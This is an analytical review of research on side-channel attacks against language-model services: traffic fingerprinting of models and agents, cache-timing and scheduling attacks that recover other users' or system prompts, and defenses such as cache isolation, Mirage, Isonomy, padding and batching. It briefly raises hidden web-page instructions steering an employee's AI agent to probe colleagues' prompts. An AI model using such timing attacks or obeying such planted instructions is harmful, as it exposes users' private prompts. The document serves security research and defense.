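Prompt categories were harder to identify. One category had a median request size of 1,388 bytes, while the medians for the others ranged from 78 to 283, so request traffic alone gave 51.7% accuracy. The 67.4% in the table is based only on the answers, so request length did not contribute to it. The classifier most often confused code with mathematics, since both tend to produce answers with several structured steps.

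### Rewording and temperature

In a separate test, Pouryousef and colleagues changed the prompts or the temperature after training the model classifier. Without either change, its accuracy was 93.2%. Adding instructions before and after each prompt reduced this to 69.5%. Accuracy was 75.0% at a temperature of 0.3, 88.8% at 0.5 and 80.0% at 1.5.

These drops apply to an observer whose examples don't match the user's settings. An observer who collected examples with varied prompts and temperatures might lose much less accuracy, but the paper does not report that test. Even the lowest accuracy was about seven times chance, so neither change hides the model.

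### What agents add

A chatbot's answer is usually one stretch of text. An agent may search the web, wait for the results, write a program, run it and summarize what it found. Each step has its own size and duration, and their order tends to suit the task.

In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) show that ChatGPT's tools ran on the provider's side, but their delays and results still affected the traffic that reached the user. A web search produced one burst during retrieval and another during the summary. An image request produced a short text, a wait and then a large transfer. A diagram request produced a text description, then a single call to an outside service and a long pause.

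Pouryousef and colleagues tested teams of two to five agents that all used the same small Llama model. The observer could see traffic between the agents and the model, but not the agents' messages to each other. Accuracy was 85.3% when every agent could talk to every other, and 86.0% when a central planner coordinated them.

Without any information about packet sizes or data volume, accuracy was still 54.0% and 58.7%, so the timing and order of the calls reveal a good deal about the task. Including sizes raised accuracy further, and several of the most useful features measured how much data the agents sent to the model. An agent sends the model new material at every step, so an observer sees a series of request sizes instead of the single one produced by a chat user's prompt.

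The observer did not need to see the entire team's traffic. Traffic from a single agent gave 66.5% accuracy in the first arrangement and 78.0% in the second, and traffic from up to four agents gave about 84% and 86%. Accuracy dropped more, from 83% to 52%, when the classifier was trained on one arrangement and tested on the other.

Some of this accuracy may come from how the researchers assembled the tasks. Four of the ten categories came from one collection of agent tasks, but the other six, including contracts and medicine, each came from a different source. A classifier could have learned the typical length and format of tasks from each source. The researchers also made the recordings inside the server, which kept them free of internet noise. The number of runs is uncertain, because it is 2,838 in the abstract and 3,970 in the methods section.

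### Fifty agents on a live service

Zhang, Deng and colleagues tested their attack, AgentPrint, on custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up for a particular purpose with their own instructions, files and tools. They chose 50 of the most popular and wrote 150 prompts for each. A script entered the prompts in a browser, and the researchers trained a neural network on the number of packets and bytes in each short interval.

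The main test used 7,311 recordings of those 50 agents. A second test added 428 recordings of 166 other agents, which the classifier had to recognize as unknown. The average F1 scores were:

| Traffic available to the observer | 50 known agents | Unknown agents added |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to ChatGPT | 0.824 | 0.812 |
| All connections during the conversation | 0.866 | 0.848 |

The second row includes visits to outside websites, which some agents link to in their answers. A separate classifier also did well at sorting traffic into five kinds of behavior, such as creating an image or calling an outside service. The paper gives its F1 score as 0.924 in the main text and 0.889 in the appendix.

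The task was easier in some ways because the researchers left out agents without special tools and discarded text-only answers shorter than 500 characters. However, they gave similar agents identical prompts to make them harder to tell apart.

The test with unknown agents was also easier than real use would be, because unknown agents supplied under 6% of the recordings. By the researchers' count, the 50 most popular custom GPTs received two-thirds of the visits to the top 500, so at least a third of visits would go to agents outside those 50. About 755,000 custom GPTs existed by October 2024. An observer looking for one rarely used agent would have the same problem with false alarms as one looking for a rare topic.

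AgentPrint's reliance on scripted sessions is another weakness. In *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (2025), website classifiers trained on scripted visits fell below 10% accuracy on traffic from 30 people browsing 20 websites. People using an agent also pause, change their minds and open other pages, so AgentPrint's scores may not hold for them.

### From agents to people

An observer who identifies the agents someone uses over several weeks might be able to infer that person's job. The paper tests this idea too, but only the first step in its argument uses recorded traffic:

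| Step | Where the data came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the agent | Recorded ChatGPT traffic | F1 score of 0.866 |
| Judge what each agent reveals | A language model's ratings of 12,432 custom GPTs | 26% point directly to an occupation, 0.9% to health status |
| Infer the job of simulated users | 3,306 profiles written by language models | Correct category among the top three guesses for 73.9% |
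| Infer the job of real people | A survey of 49 people | Correct category among the top three guesses for 69.1% |

To simulate users, one language model generated a working day for each occupation and another chose five suitable agents. The attack relied on a third model's earlier assessments of which work activities each agent could help with. A high score may therefore show little more than that language models make similar choices about which agents suit a nurse or a manager. The 73.9% figure covers only occupations where language models can help with many of the tasks. Across all 923 occupations in the database, the figure was 58.9%.

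Survey participants looked through a list of 55 agents, picked ones they would probably use at work, and ranked their top five. The researchers did not record the participants' traffic. They added random errors to the ranked lists to imitate mistakes in identifying agents.

The attack's top three guesses included the participant's occupation category 69.1% of the time. Guessing the three most common categories for everyone would have been right 67% of the time, because 33 of the 49 participants were managers, technologists, or clerks and service workers. An observer wouldn't know the mix of jobs in advance, but the 69.1% is still weak evidence that agent use reveals occupation. The attack's first guess was more informative, since it was right 46% of the time, compared with 27% for guessing that everyone was a manager.

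The inference is plausible for some professions. The first guess was right for about 90% of the medical workers in the survey, but there were only six of them. To test the whole attack, researchers would need to record people's ordinary use of agents over several weeks. *PersonaFingerprint* (2026), which infers personas from encrypted web browsing, doesn't provide this test because AI agents did the browsing.

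### When the answer matters to the user

Most people are not harmed if an observer learns which general-purpose model they use, because millions of others use the same one and the choice reveals little about any of them. Knowing the model can still help an observer prepare a further attack, because the attacks on wording and topics work best with examples from the same model.

Specialized agents are more revealing. Someone who regularly opens an agent for a particular illness or religion may give away something private even if the observer learns none of the conversation's content. According to the language model's ratings, only 110 of the 12,432 custom GPTs point directly to the user's health status and 25 to political orientation, but an observer could choose to watch for those. Traffic from a company's team of agents might similarly show a competitor that the company is reviewing contracts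 or fixing software.

Users themselves sometimes want to identify the model. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) points out that customers who buy access through resellers have no technical way to confirm which model answers them. Alhazbi and colleagues designed their method so that a customer could notice when a reseller passes off one model as another.

However, they did not test it on a reseller. A closed-world classifier can't flag an unfamiliar substitute as unknown, and an honest change of hardware could look like a change of model. They also assume that the reseller won't disguise the timing, because delays would make the service worse. Customers, unlike outside observers, can also examine the text itself. Bruckner's method compares how often a model gives different single-token answers.

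## Can one customer learn about another from the speed and order of answers?

Prefix caching can let one customer learn what others have asked, because an answer starts sooner if someone else has recently sent the same opening text. Researchers have used this timing difference on their own servers to reconstruct other people's prompts piece by piece. In 2024, an audit found that seven commercial providers shared such a cache among all their customers. The large providers now limit sharing to a single account, which protects strangers from one another but not people who use the same account.

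### Why a repeated opening is faster

To process a prompt, a model computes numbers called keys and values for each token and keeps them in memory while it writes the answer. These numbers depend on the token and everything before it, so two prompts with the same opening produce the same numbers for that opening, and the server can compute them once and reuse them. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one user who writes "Imagine you are an IT expert and tell me how to install Windows" and another who asks the same about Linux. The server only has to process the last word of the second prompt. If two prompts differ in their first token, the server can't reuse any of the numbers, even if the rest of the text is identical.

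Yan and Zhang model the time to first token of an uncached prompt as

a + bL,

where L is the number of tokens, a is a fixed overhead and b is the processing time per token. If the first h tokens are in the cache, the server skips them and saves about bh. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, measured a saving of 68 milliseconds for 1,024 cached tokens and about 300 for 4,096, using a model with eight billion parameters.

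Researchers call it a cache hit when the system reuses a stored opening and a miss when it does not. When customers share a cache, a fast start suggests that somebody recently sent the same opening. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found that the gap in starting time between hits and misses grows with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, and shrinks on faster graphics cards. The gap was negligible for a model with half a billion parameters.

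Because a partial match also saves time, someone can guess a secret one piece at a time. Suppose the secret has ten tokens, each with 1,000 plausible values. Guessing all ten at once could take 10³⁰ attempts, but guessing token by token takes at most 10,000. The smallest piece someone can check depends on the software. According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), vLLM matches whole blocks of tokens, while SGLang, another widely used serving package, finds the longest match down to the individual token. A cache that stores complete answers shows only whether the entire prompt matches.

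### Recovering prompts from the first delay

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, tested this on open-source serving software. Their classifier distinguished cache hits from misses for a single token with 99% accuracy and a false positive rate of 0.3%. They used it to recover system prompts, the hidden instructions that a developer places before a user's question. Recovery accuracy averaged 89%, with about 111 requests per recovered token. At that rate, a 200-token system prompt would take about 22,000 requests, which a provider would probably notice.

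They also studied semantic caches, which store whole answers and return them to anyone who asks a similar question. "Recommend a comedy movie" could retrieve the answer to "give me suggestions for a comedy movie". With GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, they distinguished cache hits from misses with 81% accuracy on one attempt and 95% after five. A semantic cache can therefore reveal that somebody asked about a subject even if their exact words would be hard to guess.

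Private details in prompts are often guessable too. Pennas and colleagues ran a detector for personal information on three collections of chat and assistant prompts, and it flagged 19% to 27% of them. When the details were hidden, a small language model could fill them in from context alone in 23% to 53% of the flagged prompts. This test involved no timing, but it suggests an attacker could start with a short list of good guesses.

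### When the order gives the match away

When many requests are waiting, SGLang can order them by longest prefix match, a policy that favors the prompts whose opening text matches the most of the cache, so that the server reuses stored computation before it has to discard it. If the cache holds "Imagine you are an IT expert", a waiting prompt that begins "Imagine you are an IT specialist" goes ahead of one that begins "Imagine you are an actor". A customer who sends both can tell from the order of the answers which one matched more of the cache, without measuring a difference of a few milliseconds.

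Wu and colleagues built an attack on this principle, called PromptPeek, and tested it with simulated users on a model with 13 billion parameters. When the attacker knew the prompt's template, PromptPeek recovered the user's input "fully or partially" 99% of the time. The success rate was 98% when the attacker knew the input and wanted the template, and 95% when the attacker had no background knowledge. With a known template, the attack needed only 60 requests in total to find a user's gender, age, weight and height.

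PromptPeek depends on a scheduling policy that many operators don't use. Sun and Xiao examined ten mainstream serving engines in 2026, including SGLang and vLLM, and found that all of them now default to serving requests in order of arrival. The difference in the delay before the first token remains under any of these policies.

### Which commercial services shared a cache?

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They acted as both victim and attacker, so they never probed anyone else's text. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. They compared 250 delays from such pairs with 250 delays for fresh random prompts. Without a shared cache, the two sets of delays should be similar. They reported caching only when a difference that large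 would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100 million tests.

They found caching at eight providers. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure, Perplexity and Fireworks, shared a cache among all customers. At OpenAI and Azure, this shared cache was for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search, not for the chat model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organization.

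The audit shows that strangers shared a cache, but not that they could steal each other's prompts. The test prompts were very long, which makes the difference in timing large. Even so, the average precision of timings taken from the customer's side was between 0.71 and 0.90 at six of the seven providers, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, so a single measurement would often have been misleading.

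Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organizations or updating their documentation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google limit sharing to an account, such as an organization, workspace or project, according to their current documentation, cited in Sun and Xiao's *Isonomy* (2026).

An account can still include many people who don't trust one another. Song and colleagues point out that an application built on a commercial model usually sends all its users' requests through the developer's account. They inferred which documents another user of such an application had processed. Resellers pool their customers' requests in the same way. Even within a single company, instructions hidden in a web page could make one employee's AI agent probe for other employees' prompts.

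### A busy server blurs the signal

Most of these experiments ran on quiet servers. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) instead used a live vLLM server with real users. It measured the signal with Cohen's d, the difference between the average delays of misses and hits divided by their spread. Cohen's d was 0.78 with only the real users and 0.21 with two added programs that sent requests continuously. Going from two programs to eight made no statistically detectable difference.

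Another measure, AUROC, gives the probability that a randomly chosen miss took longer than a randomly chosen hit. It fell from 0.650 to 0.531, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, when the artificial requests overlapped with about 61% of the measurement time. At full overlap it rose slightly to 0.574. The main drop also appeared on a separate setup with two graphics cards, where Cohen's d fell from 3.4 to 0.5. Two small trials with SGLang were inconclusive.

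Repeating a measurement can recover some of the lost accuracy. In the test with two programs, the miss was slower than the hit in 63% of pairs. If pairs were independent, a majority vote over nine of them would be right about 80% of the time. But the measurement is hard to repeat reliably, because the attacker's first guess puts the guessed text into the cache. Until the server discards that entry, later attempts hit whether or not anyone else sent the text.

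Abu Bakar's results suggest that success rates measured on idle servers overstate how well this kind of attack works on busy ones. He does not claim that contention is a defense. Providers keep cached text for between five minutes and 24 hours, so an attacker may be able to wait for a quiet moment.

### Separate caches and selective sharing

The simplest defense is to give each customer a separate cache. The server can do this by mixing a value unique to the customer, called a salt, into the label under which it stores each piece of text. Identical openings from two customers then get different labels, so they never match.

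With separate caches, the server must process common text again for each customer. Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, found that separate caches increased the time to first token by 2% to 9% for a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8% to 39% for one with 70 billion. The slowdown depends on how much of the reused text comes from other customers. In one collection of conversations, 25% of the cached work could be reused between users and 7% within a single user's requests. In another, the figures were 9% and 31%, so separate caches would lose far less reuse.

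Chu and colleagues designed SafeKV to share only text that appears harmless. It treats all new text as private at first. It then uses simple rules to find items such as phone numbers, a small model to check for less obvious private content, and a larger model for doubtful cases. Text that passes becomes available to everyone, but SafeKV makes it private again if the pattern of reuse looks suspicious. Compared with separate caches, SafeKV cut the extra delay by up to 41% and raised throughput by up to 2.66 times. Its weakness is that private text cleared by mistake is exposed until SafeKV detects suspicious reuse and restricts it again.

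CacheSolidarity records who first sent each piece of cached text, without judging its content. When a second customer reuses a piece, the system flags that piece and restricts what later requests can reuse beyond it. This interrupts token-by-token guessing but still lets ordinary customers share common openings. Pennas and colleagues report up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower latency than with separate caches.

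But the first reuse by another customer is still fast, which is enough for an attacker who only wants to know whether someone has recently sent a particular document. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao tested this kind of attack and measured its advantage, the probability that the attacker says "cached" when the text is cached minus the probability of saying so when it isn't. The advantage is 0 for an attacker who guesses and 1 for one who is always right. Against CacheSolidarity, the first reuse gave an advantage of 0.98. The flags also leaked information, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98, because they change how much of a later prompt can use the cache.

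### Making a cached answer look uncached

Yan and Zhang's defense, Mirage, keeps the shared cache but hides its effect on timing. The server still processes a cached prompt quickly, but a gateway holds the answer until it would have started without the cache.

Delaying only the first token would not hide a cache hit in a streamed answer. Suppose the first token of a cached answer is ready after 150 milliseconds, an uncached one would take 420, and later tokens follow every 30 milliseconds. If the gateway holds the first token until 420 milliseconds, nine more will be ready by then, and all ten will arrive together. An uncached answer's tokens would arrive one at a time, so an observer could still recognize the hit from the burst.

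Mirage therefore delays every token by the same amount. If aᵢ is the time when token i is ready and Δ is the added delay, the user receives the token at

eᵢ = aᵢ + Δ.

In the example Δ is 270 milliseconds, so the tokens arrive after 420, 450, 480 and so on, with the original gaps.

To set Δ, Mirage keeps a running estimate of how long uncached prompts of each length take under the current load. It sets the target at around the 97th percentile of those times and applies it to genuine misses too. Yan and Zhang also tried giving each hit the delay of a typical miss, which cut the average wait from 35 milliseconds to 10. But a classifier could then tell hits from misses with an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.53 under the 97th-percentile rule.

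Mirage applies the delay only when a customer seems to be guessing. It counts how many different continuations each customer tries after the same sensitive opening. The first gets an answer at full speed, but a second soon after triggers the delay. To hide the order of answers, Mirage collects answers that arrive together for the same protected opening and releases them after independent random waits.

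Yan and Zhang tested three published attacks on models with 1.8 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of success rates across the models, at the largest number of guesses they allowed:

| What the attack reads | No defense | Separate caches | SafeKV | Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First delay, to find one token | 6.2–92.4% | 0.5–1.0% | 0.5–2.0% | 0–0.2% |
| First delay, to find a name and an illness | 0–59.4% | 0% | 0% | 0–0.4% |
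| Order of answers | 67.6–81.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An ordinary first request for sensitive text took 150 milliseconds with Mirage and 149 without it. During an attack, the delay rose to 418 milliseconds. For public text, the median time to first token was 55.2 milliseconds with Mirage and 54.4 without. Under heavy load, a server with Mirage handled about 1.6 times as many requests as one with separate caches, because it didn't have to reprocess shared text.

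Yan and Zhang state three assumptions behind their security proof. The first is that Mirage has flagged the text as sensitive, linked all the guesses to the same opening and already started delaying answers. The second is that, once the first delay is known, the gaps between later tokens reveal nothing more about the cache. The third is that cache hits and misses have nearly the same distribution of first delays.

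The tests don't adequately support the second assumption. Without Mirage, a classifier given only the gaps between tokens distinguished hits from misses with an AUROC of 0.90 on the eight-billion-parameter model. With Mirage, it scored 0.53. But Mirage doesn't change those gaps, so shifting the stream can't explain the drop. Yan and Zhang say Mirage matches the first delay to current load, but this doesn't change the gaps either. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the same classifier still scored 0.63.

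The first assumption also doesn't cover the first guess, which Mirage does not delay. One guess is unlikely to find an unknown password, but it can reveal whether anyone has recently sent a known document, as it can with CacheSolidarity. Operators can configure Mirage to delay the first request too, but then every ordinary user who sends sensitive text waits about 417 milliseconds, and the customer no longer gains anything from the cache.

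### The saved time reaches the next customer

Even a perfect delay on the cached answer may not hide the cache hit. A server starts each step of work in its queue as soon as the last one finishes, so when a hit removes work, every request behind it moves forward. Sun and Xiao measured this with 16 requests queued behind a hit on 1,024 tokens, and each of the 16 finished 68 to 69 milliseconds early.

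An attacker can therefore watch their own unrelated requests instead of the one that hit the cache. Sun and Xiao tested this on one vLLM server while replaying other users' traffic from a production service. For texts of 256 tokens or more, a single attempt gave an advantage of at least 0.98 when the server was running at up to half its capacity. Because the method counts processing steps rather than measuring delays, it is much less sensitive to the contention that Abu Bakar studied.

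Random delays would have to be very large to prevent this. *Governing the KV Cache* proposes noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, but the advantage stayed above 0.98 under load with that noise. Sun and Xiao needed average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per answer to reduce the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server.

The attack tests whether a given text is in the cache and does not reconstruct an unknown prompt. With four servers sharing the load, the advantage for a text of 1,024 tokens fell to between 0.60 and 0.71. Sun and Xiao did not try the attack on a commercial service in this study, nor did they test Mirage. Because Mirage leaves the server's queue unchanged, their argument appears to apply to it.

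They also prove a general limit on what any defense can preserve. If a customer benefits from text that others have sent, the benefit must show up in something the customer can observe, and an attacker can observe the same thing. Suppose a defense limits the attacker's advantage to ε, and k other customers have sent a certain text. If R is the longest possible wait, the text can shorten a customer's average wait by at most

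R × k × ε.

A customer can gain at most 0.1 seconds if the longest wait is 10 seconds, there is one other customer, and the advantage is 0.01. If the advantage is zero, customers gain nothing from one another's text. The operator can still save computation, but only in ways that customers can't detect.

### How much of the speed can a service keep?

Sun and Xiao's system, Isonomy, is designed to capture that remaining benefit. All requests share one cache, but by default Isonomy hides any reuse of text from an earlier request, even when both requests come from the same account. When a request hits the cache, Isonomy calculates when and on which server it would have finished without the hit, and releases the answer around that time.

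Sun and Xiao tested whether customers of large services can detect each other's load. On the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini APIs, they sent either a very long prompt or a short one, then tried to tell which from the delay of another request sent just afterward. The estimated advantage was about zero on all three, with upper bounds of 0.019 to 0.037. The long prompt's own delay revealed it with an advantage of 0.79 to 0.997, so the test could detect a large effect. The time saved by a cache hit was probably too diluted to show up in another request's delay. But the tests covered only one small model per company and the routes their requests happened to take.

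In tests on up to eight servers, attempts to detect hits had an estimated advantage of at most 0.07 with Isonomy, compared with up to 0.98 without protection. For the longest texts, of 16,384 tokens, the test was too small to detect an advantage below about 0.2. Isonomy also needs adjustment for different models. On a mixture-of-experts model, which uses different parts of itself for different text, one version initially allowed an advantage of 0.71 to 0.87. Sun and Xiao then adapted it, which reduced the advantage to at most 0.034.

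When most reuse was within accounts, the faster version of Isonomy kept 98.4% of the throughput of unprotected sharing, while separate caches for each account kept 94.5%. When more of the reuse was between accounts, Isonomy kept 97.7% and separate caches kept 80.2%. Isonomy thus preserved nearly all the computation saved by sharing, even though it isolates individual requests, which is stricter than isolating accounts.

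Isonomy makes customers wait longer. In one test without attack traffic, it held cached answers for an average of 340 milliseconds and uncached ones for 19. The delay matters most to services that promise a very fast start, and little to those that can accept a first token within about a second.

Isonomy is unsuitable where customers can detect one another's load, as they could in Sun and Xiao's experiments on one to four servers. A company that runs a few servers of its own is safer giving each group of people who trust one another a separate cache, although the server then has to process some of the same text more than once.

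## How much do padding, batching and dummy packets help?

Separate caches and delayed answers protect customers from one another, but a network observer can still see the size and timing of every message. To limit this, a service can pad its messages, put several tokens in each one, or add dummy packets that carry no content. All three made attacks less accurate in published tests, but the benefit varied widely between models, and none hides everything an observer can measure.

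### Random amounts or one fixed size

Padding usually goes into an extra field that the user's app ignores. With random padding, the server picks a new amount for each message. Cloudflare adopted random padding in 2024 and considers it the simplest proposed defense against the token-length attack. With fixed padding, the server pads every message to the same size.

Suppose a server adds 0 to 48 bytes of padding to each token, with every amount equally likely. An observer who subtracts the constant part of the message is left with the token length plus the padding. If that sum is 30, the token could have any ordinary length. A two-letter token would need 28 bytes of padding and an eleven-letter token would need 19, and those amounts are equally likely. The observer therefore learns very little from a single message, unless the sum falls near one end of the range.

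Over a long answer, the padding averages out. Its mean is 24 bytes, which the observer can learn and subtract, and its standard deviation is about 14.1. When the observer estimates the average token length from n tokens, the typical error due to padding is

14.1 / √n

characters, or 1.4 for 100 tokens and 0.7 for 400. If one kind of answer averages 4.5 characters per token and another 5.5 (numbers invented for the illustration), one padded token can't separate them, but 400 tokens give a useful hint. If the server adds only 0 to 12 bytes, the error over 400 tokens is about 0.2, and the two kinds are easy to tell apart.

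Random padding should work much better against attempts to recover the wording, which need the individual lengths, than against topic classifiers, which can use totals and averages. According to *SkillWatermark* (2026), a paper on inferring private information from the traffic of AI agents, padding and token batching have made the 2024 attack on token lengths ineffective.

With fixed padding, the sizes no longer vary, so an observer has nothing to average out. But neither kind of padding hides timing, because the server still sends each message as soon as its token is ready. If it sends a 400-token answer one token at a time, the observer can measure 399 gaps between messages, however large the padding. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines size padding as changing the sizes while leaving direction and timing as they were.

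### How well padding worked

Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, a later version of their paper on speculative decoding, tested both kinds of padding. The observer again had to identify one of 50 known medical questions from packet sizes, so guessing would be right 2% of the time. The table shows the observer's accuracy at a temperature of 0.8 for three ways of guessing tokens ahead:

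| Padding per packet | LADE | REST | BiLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 100% | 49.2% |
| Random, 0–6 bytes | 25.6% | 90.4% | 26.8% |
| Random, 0–12 bytes | 13.6% | 75.6% | 11.6% |
| Random, 0–24 bytes | 8.4% | 48.0% | 5.2% |
| Random, 0–48 bytes | 3.6% | 27.2% | 4.8% |
| Fixed, 1,024 bytes | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Random padding of up to 48 bytes almost stopped the attack on LADE and BiLD. With REST, the observer still did more than 13 times as well as chance, probably because REST's pattern is so stable that the classifier can combine many small, consistent clues.

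Fixed padding reduced the attack's accuracy to 2%, no better than guessing, but this result probably overstates the protection. Padding doesn't change the number of packets, which also differs between answers. A classifier that used this number should have done better than guessing, so the one tested apparently didn't use it.

The server must also pad the whole packet, because padding each token separately still reveals how many tokens the packet holds.

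Wei and colleagues report an overhead of 230 times the original data for fixed padding to 1,024 bytes, and 5 to 8 times for random padding of up to 48 bytes. These figures include only the text of the tokens, which averaged under five bytes per packet, not the wrapper around it. If each packet also carried 91 bytes of constant data, as in Cloudflare's recorded traffic, fixed padding would make it about 12 times as large, and random padding would make it about a quarter larger. The fixed size also allows for up to 128 tokens per packet, so a service that never sends more than six at once could choose a much smaller size.

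McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding by recording new traffic from GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's Azure, with and without the random text that Microsoft had begun adding to its messages. Padding lowered the AUPRC of their LightGBM classifier, which used both sizes and times, from 97.5% to 92.9%. They attribute the remaining success to timing and to cumulative sizes that survive the padding, which fits the averaging argument.

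Timing alone probably can't explain a score that high, since the same type of classifier scored 77.2% on this model from times alone in their main experiment. But the comparison is loose. With both signals and no padding, the classifier scored only 91.3% in that experiment, which is lower than its score here with padding. The two sets of recordings evidently differ in other ways, so only the drop between the parallel recordings fairly measures the effect of padding.

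Zhang and colleagues simulated padding on their medical and legal conversations, where a classifier had to pick the right topic out of ten. They found that padding reduced its accuracy to about the level it had reached from token counts alone, meaning how many tokens arrived together. Those levels differed greatly between services:

| Service | Medical: counts and lengths | Medical: counts only | Legal: counts and lengths | Legal: counts only |
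|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek web chat | 98.2% | 73.3% | 92.9% | 54.5% |
| Chatbot on vLLM, six guesses per round | 91.6% | 77.7% | 89.6% | 64.9% |
| Chatbot built on GPT-4o | 92.0% | 11.2% | 89.2% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o API | 73.0% | 11.0% | 80.7% | 10.1% |

With padding, an observer of either GPT-4o service would have done little better than guessing, because the way the service grouped its tokens revealed almost nothing. DeepSeek and the vLLM server use speculative decoding, which guesses tokens ahead and releases them in bursts that padding does not even out. Padding therefore protects a provider that uses speculative decoding less than one that produces tokens at an even pace.

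### Sending several tokens at once

With token batching, the server waits until it has several tokens and sends them in one message, which leaves the observer fewer sizes and fewer gaps to work with. If the server sends N tokens at a time and generates R tokens per second, the first token waits an extra

(N − 1) / R

seconds. At 50 tokens per second, a batch of five delays the first text by 80 milliseconds, and new text then appears every 100. A batch of 18 delays it by 340 milliseconds, with new text every 360. The answer need not finish any later, since the server can send the last tokens without waiting for a full batch.

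Batching also saves bandwidth, because the tokens share a wrapper. With a 91-byte wrapper, five tokens of five characters each take 480 bytes when sent separately and 116 when sent together. However, batching makes text appear in jumps, and Zhang and colleagues argue that large groups noticeably worsen the user experience, which limits how many tokens a service can group.

McDonald and Bar Or simulated batching on traffic they had already recorded from several of the most exposed models. They merged messages that had arrived at the same moment, then combined every N consecutive messages into one, adding up the sizes and the time gaps. This was highly effective for most of the models, and they conclude that batches of five or more remove most of the risk. GPT-4o mini was an exception, as its score fell only from 98.2% to 94.8% with batches of five, and they could not explain why.

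The simulation may be part of the reason. It merged messages that had arrived together, then added up whole messages, wrappers included. A simulated batch could therefore contain more than five original messages, and its size would show roughly how many. A real server that puts exactly five tokens in one wrapper would not reveal this, so real batching would work somewhat better than the simulation suggests, at least for services whose messages often arrive together.

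The Whisper Leak attack still worked against some services that already grouped their tokens. In the main experiment, it scored above 90% against Qwen2.5 Plus and Claude 3 Haiku, which averaged 4.4 and 6 tokens per message, and 84.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged about 18.

These scores don't show that batching had no effect, because there are no recordings of the same models sending one token at a time. Qwen's answers about money laundering may have been very easy to recognize. The figures for tokens per message are also averages, so they don't show how much message sizes varied. McDonald and Bar Or suspect that the providers group tokens to reduce network events or screen updates, not for privacy. If a server sends whatever has accumulated since its last message, its messages are larger when the model generates text faster, so their sizes reveal its pace. The simulated batches,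 by contrast, always combined the same number of messages.

Zhang and colleagues tested two services that used GPT-4o. The chatbot they had built sent one token at a time, while the API usually sent two. For medical conversations, the topic classifier was 92% accurate on the chatbot and 73% accurate on the API. For legal conversations, it was 89% accurate on the chatbot and 81% on the API. Pairing tokens thus helped, but an observer could still pick the right topic out of ten about three times in four.

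Wei and colleagues grouped tokens differently, by holding back the output of several rounds of speculative decoding. When they combined 20 rounds, the observer's accuracy on known questions fell as low as 9% with LADE, 11% with BiLD and 52% with REST. When users reworded the questions, it fell to 5%, 4% and 18%. Random padding of up to 48 bytes did better than this on all three schemes, although the observer in that test had 20 training recordings of each question instead of 30. Combining 20 rounds also causes a long delay. If each round takes 30 milliseconds, the first text appears 570 milliseconds late.

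A group of 20 rounds still varies in size with the number of correct guesses, which may explain why REST remained so exposed. Putting a fixed number of tokens in each group would remove that variation, but the groups would then fill faster when the text is easy to guess and slower when it is hard, and an observer could measure the difference in timing.

### Dummy packets

Dummy packets look like pieces of an answer, but the user's app discards them. The server sends the real tokens without delay and doesn't change their sizes, so the protection depends on observers not being able to tell real packets from dummies.

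McDonald and Bar Or simulated this by adding dummies to recorded traffic at random moments, about two for each genuine message, with sizes drawn to resemble the real ones. The total traffic grew to two or three times its original volume. The table gives the AUPRC before and after:

| Model and host | Sizes only | Times only |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini (xAI) | 90.0% → 72.1% | 70.4% → 66.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 (Microsoft) | 87.8% → 70.8% | 63.7% → 60.9% |
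| GPT-4.1 nano (OpenAI) | 95.1% → 84.3% | 77.1% → 72.0% |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 95.3% → 88.6% | 64.4% → 64.6% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.2% → 93.8% | 79.6% → 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano (Microsoft) | 86.6% → 83.1% | 83.6% → 75.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 80.5% → 79.4% | 81.1% → 77.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 81.0% → 81.7% | 82.2% → 81.7% |

Dummy packets cut the size-based score by 17 to 18 points for Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek R1, but had no effect on the score for Gemini 1.5 Flash. On average, they lowered size-based scores by about 8 points and timing-based scores by about 3. Some of the protection may have come from merging messages that arrived within 5 milliseconds of each other, which the researchers did before adding the dummies. DeepSeek R1's size-based score started at 87.8% in this test, whereas all three classifiers had scored above 95% in the main experiment.

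Zhang and colleagues inserted dummy packets, which were copies of existing packets, at random positions. Adding up to 20% more packets usually made little difference, but larger amounts cut the classifier's accuracy sharply. For legal conversations with DeepSeek, the classifier identified which of ten topics was being discussed 94% of the time with 20% dummies, 24% with 50%, and 12% with as many dummies as genuine packets. On the chatbot built on GPT-4o, accuracy was 90% with 50% dummies but dropped to 39% when more were added.

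These sudden drops may be due more to the classifier than to the defense. For medical conversations on one vLLM setup, accuracy was 69% with 1% dummies, 94% with 5%, and 30% with 20%. Adding dummies should not make the task easier, so the training was probably unstable, and a better classifier might have stayed accurate with larger amounts too. The Whisper Leak simulation used even more dummies, and its classifiers kept most of their accuracy.

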